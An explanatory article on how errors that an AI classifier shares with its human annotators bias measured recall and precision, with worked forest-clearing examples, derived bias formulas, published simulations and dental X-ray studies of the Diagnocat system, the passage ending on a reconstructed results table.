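# How errors shared by an AI system and its human annotators bias measured recall and precision

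## How human labels are used to score an AI system

An AI classifier sorts cases into categories. It may pick out the X-rays that show a fracture, the abstracts that belong in a literature review, or the satellite images that show cleared forest. To measure its accuracy, researchers usually have people label the same cases and count how often the AI's answers match. But when a person and the AI make the same mistake on a case, the match counts as a success for the AI. With enough of these matches, the AI's score is higher than its real accuracy.

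The labels used to score an AI system are called the reference standard. *Scope and challenges of machine learning-based diagnosis and prognosis in clinical dentistry* defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a reference without errors. Human labels are seldom free of errors. When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, and *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between expert interpreters of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing.

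Strictly speaking, comparing an AI system's output with human labels measures agreement. In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) say that the ordinary medical study evaluates the agreement between a new test and the reference standard, assuming that the reference detects the patient's true state. AI evaluations rest on the same assumption. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a framework for evaluating models with human auditors, treats human labels as correct throughout its main analysis. Its appendix shows that even small human error rates can produce a systematic bias when the evaluation covers many cases.

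### Recall, precision and the two-by-two table

Suppose an AI system looks for cleared forest in 1,000 satellite images, and 100 of them really do show a clearing. Crossing the AI's output with the truth gives four counts:

| | Forest truly cleared | Forest truly intact |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the image | 80 true positives | 20 false positives |
| AI does not flag it | 20 false negatives | 880 true negatives |

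Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the AI flags. It equals true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives, which here is 80/100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. It equals true positives divided by true positives plus false positives, which also happens to be 80/100. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 100/1,000, or 10%.

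These are *true* recall and *true* precision, because the columns group the images by what actually happened to the forest. An evaluator rarely has that information, so they group the images by an annotator's labels instead and apply the same two formulas. The results are *measured* recall and *measured* precision, which Foody calls apparent values.

### What a wrong label does to the score

The AI's output doesn't depend on who labels the images, so a wrong label moves a case to the other column within the same row of the table. Whether this raises or lowers the AI's score depends on the AI's output for that case. The table below shows the effect of one wrong label, compared with a correct label on the same image.

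| Truth | Annotator's label | AI's output | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Intact | Flagged | Falls | Falls |
| Cleared | Intact | Not flagged | Rises | Unchanged |
| Intact | Cleared | Not flagged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Intact | Cleared | Flagged | Rises | Rises |

A label error can penalise the AI for a correct answer, as when the annotator overlooks a clearing that the AI found. It can also hide an AI error. If both overlook the clearing, the AI's miss is not counted. Some label errors have no effect on a particular score. Precision is calculated only from flagged images, so a wrong label on an unflagged image does not change it.

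When there are more than two categories, correcting a wrong label can also leave the score unchanged, because the AI and the annotator can both be wrong and still disagree. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), language models had to decide whether sentences about the minimum wage argued for it, against it, or neither. GPT-4o differed from the annotators on 31 sentences. When the researchers reread them, they found that the annotators had been wrong and the model right on 13. On one more, the third option was correct, so the model was rightly marked wrong even though the label was also wrong. o3-mini differed from the annotators on 35 sentences, of which 10 were annotator errors and 4 were errors by both.

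Counting GPT-4o's 13 sentences as correct would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. The researchers call that conclusion premature because nobody had reread the sentences on which the model and the annotators agreed. The percentages imply a total of 200 sentences, with agreement on 169. If the model and the annotators were both wrong on 13 of those 169, or one in thirteen, accuracy would return to 84.5%. The researchers suspect that such cases are very rare, because sentences that produce agreement are probably easier, but they decline to estimate how many there are.

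### Why people and models fail on the same cases

A shared error is a case that the AI and the reference standard both get wrong in the same direction, either a shared miss or a shared false alarm. Some shared errors occur by chance. If the AI and the annotator each miss 20% of clearings, chance predicts that both will miss 4%. Among cases with the same true status, their errors are independent if they coincide no more often than chance predicts, and correlated if they coincide more often. The comparison is restricted to cases with the same true status because two competent raters agree on most images simply because both can see the forest, and that agreement doesn't show that their errors are correlated.

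There are several reasons to expect the annotator's and the model's errors to be correlated. Some cases are hard for anyone, such as a small clearing under haze. The annotator and the model may both work from the same incomplete information. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* includes dental models whose reference is a dentist's reading of the same X-ray. The developers may have trained the model on labels from annotators with similar habits. The reviewer may also have seen the model's answer before giving a verdict, and Fierenz and colleagues warn that this lapse in blinding leads to overestimated accuracy.

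A recent framework helps to sort out which human errors an AI system is likely to share. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research and psychological testing and write the error in a label as a sum:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j is the difficulty of case j, ρ_i is the stable tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is momentary noise on occasion t, such as tiredness or distraction. Momentary noise should add little correlation between the annotator's errors and the model's, because an annotator's tiredness on a given afternoon does not affect the model's output. A stable tendency can make their errors correlate if the model leans the same way. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, recount Reidsma and Carletta's finding that a classifier that overuses the same category as the annotator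 often scores better against the annotator's labels than against the real data, whereas random noise in the labels often lowers the score.

Item difficulty can affect every rater at once. Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 items from a task in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The odds of an annotator departing from the consensus label were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, while sentence length and word overlap did almost nothing to predict these departures. Some of the difference results from the method, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items partly from the pattern of annotations.

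### Sixty easy cases and forty hard ones

Differences in difficulty between images can alone make the AI's and the annotator's errors correlated. Suppose that 60 of the 100 images with a clearing are easy because they show wide bare ground in full sun, and that the AI and the annotator always find these. The other 40 are hard, and each rater finds half of them, independently of the other. Both raters then find 10 of the hard images, only the AI finds 10, only the annotator finds 10, and neither finds the remaining 10.

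The AI and the annotator each find 60 + 20 = 80 clearings and have 60 + 10 = 70 in common. Measured against the annotator's labels, the AI's recall is 70/80 = 87.5%, but its true recall is 80%. The 10 clearings that neither found are counted as true negatives, so an evaluator who reviews only disagreements will not find them.

Measured precision, by contrast, is too low. The AI flagged 100 images, 80 of them correctly, so its true precision is 80%. If the annotator raises no false alarms, only 70 of the 100 are labeled as clearings, because the annotator missed 10 that the AI found. Those 10 are scored as false alarms, which lowers measured precision to 70%.

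If the errors had been independent across all 100 clearings, the two raters would have had 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 finds in common, and measured recall would have been 64/80, which equals the true recall of 80%. The six extra joint finds account for the whole bias. Neither rater copied the other, and their outcomes were independent on any single image. The correlation comes entirely from mixing easy images with hard ones.

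The same holds for any mixture. Let p(x) be the chance that a rater finds clearing x, and let it be the same for both raters. The share of clearings that both find is the average of p(x)², whereas it would be the square of the average of p(x) if their calls were independent across the whole set. The difference is the variance of p(x), which is zero only when every clearing is equally hard to find. In the example it is (0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × 0.5²) − 0.8² = 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06. This variance is also c1, the covariance of the two raters' positive calls among the true positives, and the bias in measured recall depends on it.

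Software engineers found this result decades ago, when they hoped to make systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Their central idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, is that the probability of failure varies with the difficulty of the input. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examined the same question with programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, 27 versions never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. The failures were not independent, and some versions failed on the same inputs even though different agents had written them in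 different programming languages.

How much the score rises also depends on how many true cases the reference misses. In the forest example, the two raters' finds have a correlation of 0.375. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example with a similar correlation, 0.4, but a much weaker reference that detects only half of the true cases. A test with a true recall of 80% then scores 96%, instead of the 80% it would score if the errors were independent.

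All of this assumes that the AI and the annotator find the same cases hard, which is sometimes true. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, graded the difficulty of 470 news and Reddit texts by how much their annotators initially disagreed and how confident they felt. Four language models, each with five prompts, were wrong on average 24% of the time on the easy texts, 36% on the moderate ones and 51% on the hard ones. The annotators had settled their disagreements by discussion before the scoring, so these are not errors shared with the final labels, though a model may have been marked wrong unfairly where a discussion ended in the wrong label. But the pattern suggests that shared errors would have been most common among the hard texts if the researchers had used one annotator's first judgement as the reference.

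*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found the opposite on a different set of tasks. Human raters did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on questions about images (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the images. Only the order can be compared, because the human and model figures come from different selections of questions.

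If people and models struggle with different cases, measured recall can be too low instead of too high. Suppose the AI and the annotator both still find the 60 easy clearings, but the AI misses 20 that the annotator always finds, and the annotator misses a different 20 that the AI always finds. Each finds 80 of the 100 clearings, so the AI's true recall is 80%. But the AI finds only 60 of the annotator's 80, so its measured recall is 75%. An evaluator therefore has to check for each task whether people and the AI find the same cases difficult.

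### Agreement between annotators as a safeguard

Keeping only the items on which two annotators agree removes some hard cases but leaves others in the data. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimated how many remain, using a simple model in which annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones by independent coin flips. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both categories equally common. Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then 0.8, which most researchers accept as good. Under the model, the 100 disagreements are all hard items, and about 100 more hard items should be among the agreements because the coin flips matched. With 95% confidence, there are no more than 125 of these, or nearly 14% of the agreed set. More annotators help because they are less likely to all agree by chance. In a similar example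 with five annotators and 660 unanimous items, hard items make up no more than 5% of the unanimous set, at the same level of confidence.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing on items that annotators agree on because they want to know how an algorithm performs on easy items. In the forest example, this would give a less accurate estimate of recall over all clearings than using a single annotator. Two annotators of equal skill would agree on 70 clearings, 60 easy and 10 hard, and the AI would find 65 of them. Measured recall would be 93%, but true recall is 80%.

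### Cases with no settled answer

A hard case can still have a true answer. A visit to the site would show whether someone cut down the trees under the haze. The labels of ObjectNet, a collection of photographs for testing image recognition, come from how the photographs were taken. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) points out that an annotator who calls one of those labels wrong may be unable to recognise the object. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put medical conditions in this group of hard cases, since even the hardest diagnosis presumably has a true label.

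They contrast this with hard items in linguistics, whose correct label nobody can determine under the current theory. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition in judging how similar stories are, seems to have contained many of these. The organisers looked for annotation errors among the items on which most systems disagreed with the human label, and found no clear errors, only highly ambiguous stories. One participating team had people relabel a sample and found that language models agreed with the official labels more closely than the new human labels did. It would be odd to conclude from this that the models were more accurate than people, since people had not settled what the correct labels were.

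Chew and colleagues allow for such tasks by giving each annotator their own truth, which combines a shared interpretation with a stable personal departure from it. When their annotators reviewed their own work two months later, they were less likely to reject a label they had given to an ambiguous item than one they had given to a clear item, even though they had departed from the consensus more often on the ambiguous items. On items like these, true recall has no definite value until the evaluator decides whose interpretation counts. Without that decision, a match between the AI and an annotator shows only that they agree.

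## A simulated classifier with known truth: when shared errors raise the scores and when they lower them

A researcher who simulates a classifier decides which cases are truly positive, and so can compare the measured scores with the true ones. Medical researchers made such comparisons decades ago. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that errors in the reference standard distort the usual measures in predictable directions, and that the distortion can be large even when the reference is highly accurate. One of Valenstein's hypothetical tests has a true recall of 98% but a measured recall of 67.1%, according to Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*.

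In that example, the measured score is far too low. Errors that the AI shares with the annotator raise it. Which effect is larger depends on how often the annotator raises false alarms, how many of the annotator's errors the AI repeats, and how common the positive cases are.

### Deriving the bias

Both measured scores start from the same count, the cases that the AI and the annotator both call positive.

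Let π be the prevalence. The AI and the human annotator have true recall s_A and s_H, and they raise false alarms on shares f_A and f_H of the true negatives. If their errors were independent, both would flag a share s_A s_H of the true positives and a share f_A f_H of the true negatives. Correlation changes these shares to s_A s_H + c1 and f_A f_H + c0, where c1 and c0 are the covariances of their positive calls among true positives and true negatives. As shares of all cases:

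P(both positive) = π(s_A s_H + c1) + (1 − π)(f_A f_H + c0)

P(human positive) = π s_H + (1 − π) f_H

P(AI positive) = π s_A + (1 − π) f_A

Measured recall is P(both positive) / P(human positive). To find its bias, subtract the true recall s_A, which over the same denominator is s_A × P(human positive). The term π s_A s_H cancels, leaving:

measured recall − true recall = [π c1 + (1 − π) c0 − (1 − π) f_H (s_A − f_A)] / P(human positive)

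In the forest example, π c1 represents the clearings that the AI and the annotator both find beyond those expected by chance, and (1 − π) c0 represents their extra shared false alarms. Both terms raise measured recall when the errors are correlated. The subtracted term is the reduction in measured recall caused by the annotator's false alarms, each of which adds an image of intact forest to the list of clearings the AI is supposed to find. With independent errors, the AI flags these images at the rate f_A, which is lower than the rate s_A at which it flags real clearings, so including them lowers its measured recall.

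Measured precision is P(both positive) / P(AI positive), and true precision is π s_A / P(AI positive). The difference is:

measured precision − true precision = [π c1 + (1 − π)(f_A f_H + c0) − π s_A (1 − s_H)] / P(AI positive)

The term (1 − π)(f_A f_H + c0) is the share of all cases that are shared false alarms, including those that coincide by chance. Scoring against the annotator's labels counts them all as correct flags. The subtracted term, π s_A (1 − s_H), is the share of cases that the AI would find and the annotator would miss if their errors were independent. Scoring against the labels counts these correct finds as false alarms. Correlation among the true positives makes the actual share smaller by π c1, because the annotator then misses fewer of the clearings that the AI finds.

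Measured precision is therefore too high when there are more shared false alarms than correct finds that the annotator missed, and too low when there are fewer.

Hawkins and colleagues analyse recall by counting the wrong labels in each cell of the table. They find that these errors can raise measured recall, lower it, or cancel out and leave it correct. They advise considerable caution with any general statement about the direction of the bias.

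Neither formula contains the number of cases, so labelling more images to the same standard only narrows the margin of error around the wrong value. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for checking satellite maps, gives an example in which 100 sites with 99% accurate labels produce a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 sites with 95% accurate labels.

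### An annotator who raises no false alarms

If the annotator never labels an intact forest as cleared, f_H and c0 are both zero. The bias in measured recall is then c1/s_H, so any positive correlation among the true positives raises the score. In the earlier example with 60 easy and 40 hard clearings, the bias is 0.06/0.8 = 0.075, which matches the 7.5 points by which measured recall exceeded the truth.

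Measured precision, however, cannot exceed true precision here. There are no shared false alarms to raise it, and every correct find that the annotator missed lowers it. If the annotator finds everything the AI correctly finds, measured precision equals true precision. An evaluator who trusts the annotators' positive labels but suspects that they miss some positives can therefore treat measured precision as a lower limit on true precision. Measured recall from the same labels may be too high.

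### Adding false alarms to the forest example

Now suppose the annotator also raises 20 false alarms among the 900 intact forests, as the AI does. Each now flags 100 images. The AI's true recall and true precision are still 80%, and the two still flag 70 of the same clearings. Anywhere from 0 to 20 of their false alarms could fall on the same images.

| Shared false alarms | Images both call cleared | Measured recall | Measured precision |
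|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 75 | 75% | 75% |

The scores are correct at 10 shared false alarms because the annotator also missed 10 clearings that the AI found, and the two groups of wrong labels cancel out. Both scores are too low when there are fewer shared false alarms and too high when there are more.

By chance, the AI and the annotator would share only about 0.4 false alarms (20 × 20/900). They share five, more than ten times as many, and their errors among the clearings are also correlated. Yet measured recall and precision are both five points below their true values. So even when the AI and the annotator err together more often than chance predicts, the scores are not necessarily too high.

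A score can be correct even when the list of errors behind it is misleading. With 10 shared false alarms, comparing the AI's answers with the labels gives 40 AI errors, which is the true number, but only 20 of those listed are real. On the other 20 images, the AI was right and the annotator was wrong. Another 20 real AI errors are counted as correct answers because the annotator made the same mistakes. A developer who studied the 40 listed errors to improve the model would be misled by half of them.

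### Foody's simulation

Foody (2023) simulated a classifier that has a recall of 80% and raises false alarms on 20% of true negatives. To see how its scores change with prevalence, Foody scored it at prevalences from 1% to 99%, against references that mislabel 2%, 10% or 18% of the cases in each class. Each combination had two versions. In one, the reference errors are independent of the classifier's. In the other, the classifier is also wrong on every case that the reference mislabels.

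Foody's worked example has 1,000 cases, a prevalence of 10% and a reference with 10% errors:

| | Perfect reference | Fully overlapping errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 80 | 170 | 90 |
| Only the classifier positive | 180 | 90 | 170 |
| Only the reference positive | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Both negative | 720 | 730 | 650 |
| Recall | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| Precision | 31% | 65% | 35% |

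The classifier's output is the same in every column. It flags 260 cases, of which 80 are truly positive. The reference misses 10 of the 100 true positives and wrongly labels 90 of the 900 true negatives as positive. When the errors overlap completely, the classifier also flags all 90 of these negatives, so they count as correct. Measured precision is then 170/260, more than double the true precision of 80/260. The shared misses have a smaller effect because there are only 10 of them.

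With complete overlap, the scores can only rise, because every wrong label makes a classifier error count as correct and none makes a correct answer count as an error. Foody found that overlapping errors inflate recall and precision at every prevalence, which follows from this design.

When the errors are independent, measured recall falls to 50%, because 90 of the 180 cases that the reference calls positive are false alarms, and the classifier flags only 18 of those. But measured precision rises from 31% to 35%, because those 18 shared false alarms outnumber the 8 true positives that the classifier found and the reference missed. The difference of 10, divided by the 260 cases the classifier flagged, gives the extra four points.

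This contradicts the paper's conclusion that independent errors lead to underestimates of both recall and precision. The paper's discussion section is more accurate, and reports that precision is too high over part of the range. The formula shows that, with independent errors, measured precision is too high whenever true precision is below f_H / (f_H + 1 − s_H). This threshold is 50% for a reference with equal error rates in both classes. Foody's classifier has a true precision of 50% at a prevalence of 20%, so independent errors raise its measured precision when prevalence is lower than that.

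The same formula applies when human auditors mark a model's answers right or wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the bias as α_H(1 − θ) − (1 − s_H)θ, where θ is the model's true accuracy, s_H is the share of correct answers that the auditors accept, and α_H is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If the auditors reject 5% of correct answers and accept 5% of wrong ones, their errors lower the score of a model that is right 90% of the time to 86% and raise the score of a model that is right 30% of the time to 32%, narrowing the gap between them.

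Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, acknowledges that measured precision can be too high even when the classifier's and reference's errors are independent. The study simulates a classifier with 85% accuracy in each class and bases some of its references on published maps of surface water. In one scenario, water covers 22% of the area, and the reference correctly identifies 99.5% of the water and 98.4% of the dry land. Independent errors raise measured precision here because the classifier's true precision, about 62%, is below the threshold of 0.016/(0.016 + 0.005), or 76%. The bias is a fraction of a percentage point.

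The size of the exceptions at low abundance depends on the abundance, although the study describes them as small. When water covers 1% of the area and the reference is 86% accurate, the formula gives a true precision of 5% and a measured precision of 18%.

At the other extreme, Foody tested a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss against a reference with 30% errors, all of which the classifier repeated. Its measured Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score that is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier, reached 0.65. If half the cases are positive, its measured recall and precision are both 80%. An actual coin toss would not score this high, because its errors would be independent of the annotator's. The example shows how large the bias can become, but few real systems are likely to resemble it.

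### Why correlated errors do not always inflate the scores

Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, had already challenged the view that correlated errors lead to overestimates. They derived the bias in recall from the prevalence, the true accuracy of the test and the two covariances, and showed that it can be positive or negative. In their example, the test and the reference each have 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, and their errors have a moderate positive correlation. Measured recall is too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence.

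If the covariance is 0.08 in both groups, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, the numerator of the recall bias is 0.08 − 0.12(1 − π). This is positive only when the prevalence π is above one third. The numerator of the precision bias is 0.12 − 0.20π, which is positive only when the prevalence is below 60%.

| Prevalence | True recall | True precision | Measured recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
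| 10% | 80% | 31% | 69% |
| 33% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 60% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 88% |

Measured recall and measured precision are equal in every row because the test and the reference label the same number of cases positive. Both are too high when prevalence is between one third and 60%, and outside that range one is too high and the other too low. At a prevalence of 10%, an evaluator would underestimate recall by 11 points and overestimate precision by 38.

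Both papers are right about the cases they consider, which differ in how completely the errors overlap. In Foody's version with overlapping errors, the classifier repeats every error in the reference. With the rates and covariances in the table above, the test repeats 60% of the reference's errors, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. In the remaining 40%, the test is right but is scored as wrong.

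The covariance alone does not show this difference, because it is also 0.08 in both groups in Foody's example. The reference in that example makes half as many errors, so the same covariance means that the errors overlap completely.

Foody's table can also be used to calculate how much overlap inflates each score. Suppose the classifier repeats a share q of the reference's 10 misses and the same share of its 90 false alarms. The classifier and the reference then both call 70 + 100q cases positive. If their errors are independent, q is 0.2, and if they overlap completely, q is 1. At this prevalence, measured recall, (70 + 100q)/180, exceeds the true 80% only when q is above 0.74, meaning that the classifier repeats about three quarters of the reference's errors. Measured precision, (70 + 100q)/260, exceeds the true 31% when q is above 0.10, so it is too high even when the errors are independent.

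### How prevalence changes the bias

Recall measured against a perfect reference does not depend on prevalence, because it is computed only over the truly positive cases. An imperfect reference makes it depend on prevalence, because measured recall then averages over both the cases the annotator correctly calls positive and the annotator's false alarms. As truly positive cases become rarer, the false alarms make up a larger share of the annotator's positives, and measured recall depends more on how often the AI repeats them.

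In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, measured recall falls from 85% to 15% when positives are very rare and the errors are independent, even with highly accurate ground data. Nearly all the cases that the reference labels positive are then actually negative, and the classifier flags them at its false-alarm rate of 15%.

The annotators' count of positives can be just as misleading. Foody found that when true prevalence is 1%, a reference with 18% independent errors gives an estimate more than 18 times too high. If the annotators' positive rate is close to their likely false-alarm rate, an evaluator has reason to distrust measured recall.

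The constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how much a reference's false alarms matter. The inflated score of 96% came from a comparison with blood culture, which raises no false alarms. The example also has a hypothetical second reference that finds 85% of typhoid cases and raises false alarms on 15% of other patients. At a prevalence of 20%, the same test's measured recall against this reference is 51% with independent errors, 66.8% with a correlation of 0.4, and 78.6% with a correlation of 0.7. Even at 0.7, measured recall is slightly below the true 80%, but the formula gives a measured precision of 95%, far above the true 67%.

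Prevalence also affects comparisons between test sets. When positive cases are rare in practice, researchers often add more of them to a test set. With the rates in the table above, measured recall would be 84% on a set with 50% positives and 69% on a set with 10% positives, although the model's true recall is 80% on both. Someone comparing the results might conclude that the model performs worse under realistic conditions, when only the mix of cases has changed.

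### Rules of thumb and corrections

Tyukavina and colleagues advise mapmakers that reference errors typically lead to underestimates of accuracy when they are independent of the map's errors, and to overestimates when they are correlated with them. In one of their examples with independent errors, taken from earlier work by Foody, the map is 90% accurate, the reference is 95% accurate, and the class of interest covers 20% of the area. Measured recall is 76.1% instead of 90%, and measured precision is 67.3% instead of 69.2%. Foody (2010) also reported an example in which correlated errors led to a 12.3% overestimate of recall.

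The first half of the rule always holds for recall if the reference raises any false alarms and the map is better than chance. It fails for precision when true precision is low, which is common when searching for something rare. The second half is reliable for recall only when overlap is high. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) avoids the rule and notes that dependent errors can bias measured performance in either direction.

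Correlated errors can change the ranking of systems as well as their scores. Tyukavina and colleagues describe an experiment by Radoux and Bogaert, who simulated maps with overall accuracies between 80% and 93%. For each map, they built a separate reference set in which half the errors were correlated with that map's errors. Each map ranked as the most accurate when its own reference set was used, even though the maps' true accuracies differed by up to 13 points. The comparison would have been fair if the reference errors had been equally correlated with all the maps or independent of all of them.

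*The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compares AI-assisted transcription of printed directories with manual data entry. It reports precision and recall only as measures of agreement with the manual transcription, because that transcription may contain errors too. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so two errors on the same case always agree. In transcription, however, two people who misread the same name will often write down different wrong names, so independent errors usually lower agreement. If independent errors never produce the same wrong value, agreement is (1 − e_m)(1 − e_r), where e_m and e_r are the error rates of the extraction method and the reference. With an error rate of 5% in each, agreement is about 90%.

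According to *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026), test approval and validation routinely rely on apparent (measured) performance rather than true performance because it is convenient.

If the annotators' error rates are available from another study, an evaluator can try to correct the scores. The usual method, which Staquet and colleagues published in 1981, assumes independent errors and solves for the true recall. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on simulated data. It recovered the true scores when the errors were independent, although it could give impossible values at very high or very low prevalence. It failed when the covariances between the errors were not close to zero.

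One of their scenarios has a test with 80% recall and specificity, a reference with 90% for both, and a covariance of 0.05 in each group. At a prevalence of 30%, the formula gives a measured recall of 82%, close to the true 80%. The correction raises this to 101%, because the reference's false alarms were offsetting most of the effect of the correlated errors, and the correction removes only the false alarms' effect. An evaluator can tell that 101% is wrong. At a prevalence of 50%, however, the corrected recall is 92.5%, which looks plausible but is much further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 84%.

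## Dental radiographs: one AI product scored against two reference standards

With real X-rays, unlike simulated cases, someone has to find out which patients have the disease. Dental researchers have done this for apical periodontitis, an inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root that usually starts with an infection inside the tooth. The inflammation destroys bone, and the damage can appear on an X-ray as a dark patch. Several AI systems look for these patches on periapical radiographs, small X-rays that show a few teeth and their roots.

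Alkhattab and Bokhary's October 2026 review, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, argues that most published accuracy figures for such systems measure agreement with a dentist who read the same image, and that dentists miss much of the disease when reading these images.

### What a dental X-ray does not show

Kanagasingam, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic accuracy of periapical radiography and cone beam computed tomography*, imaged jaw sections from unclaimed bodies, containing 67 teeth, then examined the tissue to see which roots were diseased. Five raters detected 27% of the disease on a single digital radiograph, 38% with two extra views from different angles, and 89% on cone-beam CT, a scan that shows the jaw in three dimensions. They raised false alarms on about 1% of healthy cases with radiographs and on none with CT.

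A person who labels radiographs therefore makes almost no errors other than misses. As with the forest annotator who raised no false alarms, misses shared with the AI can then make measured recall too high, but not measured precision.

A radiograph flattens the jaw into one plane, so healthy bone in front of or behind a lesion can hide it. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a simulation, built from a detailed scan of a cadaver's jaw, in which lesions inside the spongy bone were invisible below 1 mm at an incisor, 2 mm at a premolar and 3 mm at a molar. Neither a dentist nor a model can find a lesion that leaves no mark on the image, except by guessing. These lesions are like the hard clearings in the forest example, except that here the difficulty lies in the image that the dentist and the model both use.

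Some of the lesions that dentists miss leave a trace in the image. In one study that the review covers, measurements of texture distinguished healthy areas from areas where only CT had shown a lesion. A model could in principle learn to use this information, but a model trained on dentists' labels learns to classify areas with missed lesions as healthy.

How much disease dentists miss on radiographs is uncertain. In *Endodontic disease detection*, Yapp, Brennan and Ekpo (2021) found only three studies that met their criteria, which included having an independent reference standard. One was the study of 67 teeth. In another, also on cadavers, recall on radiographs was 60%. In a series of 1,508 teeth in living patients, with CT as the reference, recall was 55%.

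### Where 44 studies got their labels

Alkhattab and Bokhary read the methods sections of 44 studies of AI systems for apical periodontitis and recorded where the reference labels came from.

| Source of the reference labels | Systems that read X-rays | Systems that read CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| A person's reading of the same image | 23 | 10 |
| Not stated | 1 | 0 |
| CT scan of the same tooth | 5 | 0 |
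| Tissue examination | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome of treatment years later | 2 | 0 |
| Same image combined with other information | 1 | 1 |

In 34 of the 44 studies (77%), either the reference was a reading of the same image or the paper did not say what it was. Only six studies used a reference that came from other information and showed the state of the tooth at the time of the X-ray. Two studies used later outcomes as the reference, to test whether the AI could predict the result of treatment.

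No CT system was scored against a reference independent of the scan it analyzed. CT shows more disease than an X-ray does, but a reader and a model using the same scan can still miss the same small lesions. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* tested the commercial product Diagnocat on CT scans of 358 root-filled teeth, against a consensus of people who had read the same scans. Among the lesions those readers saw, Diagnocat's recall was 33.6% for lesions under 1 mm and at least 80% for lesions of 1 to 5 mm.

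Only 17 of the 44 studies reported how well the annotators agreed on the reference labels. In a separate study of 1,717 radiographs, two specialists working independently disagreed on 22% of the teeth. Better agreement would make the labels more consistent, but two readers can still both mistake a diseased tooth for a healthy one.

The 77% figure applies to these 44 studies and may not hold for the whole field. The search was not designed to be exhaustive, and five of the studies share a labelling platform or authors. The language model Claude Opus 5 helped with screening and coding. The authors checked every classification of a reference standard against the study's text, but no second person coded the studies independently.

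### Two evaluations of Diagnocat

Diagnocat also reads ordinary dental X-rays, and two research groups have tested it against different reference standards. Issa, Jaber and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis*, gave it 20 radiographs showing 60 teeth. A radiology expert and a trainee read the same images and classified 13 teeth as diseased. Diagnocat flagged 12 of the 13 and one other tooth, so its measured recall and precision were both 12/13, or 92.3%.

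*The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* (Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, 2025) tested Diagnocat on X-rays of 339 teeth from patients who had also had CT scans for earlier clinical trials. Two endodontists (root canal specialists) had read the scans without seeing the X-ray results and found lesions on 121 teeth. Diagnocat found 58 of these, a recall of 47.9%. Two other endodontists, reading the same X-rays, found 79 of the 121, or 65.3%.

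The two recall figures differ by 44 points, but the studies differed in more than the reference. Issa and colleagues chose clear, high-resolution images. Almost all the teeth in the later study were molars, which are hard to read on an X-ray, and all of them needed root canal treatment. Issa and colleagues counted a lesion in any tooth that scored above the lowest grade on a five-point scale, while the later study counted only dark areas at least twice as wide as the normal gap around the root. The sample of 13 diseased teeth was also very small, so the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to nearly 100%. Alkhattab and Bokhary therefore use the two results to illustrate what a change of reference can do, without claiming that it explains the whole gap.

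The later study allows a cleaner comparison. Its published counts are enough to reconstruct how Diagnocat and the endodontists who read the X-rays did on the same teeth:

| Who flagged the tooth on the X-ray | Lesion on CT | No lesion on CT |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 57 | 0 |
| Only the endodontists | 22 | 5 |
| Only Diagnocat | 1 | 10 |
| Neither | 41 | 203 |

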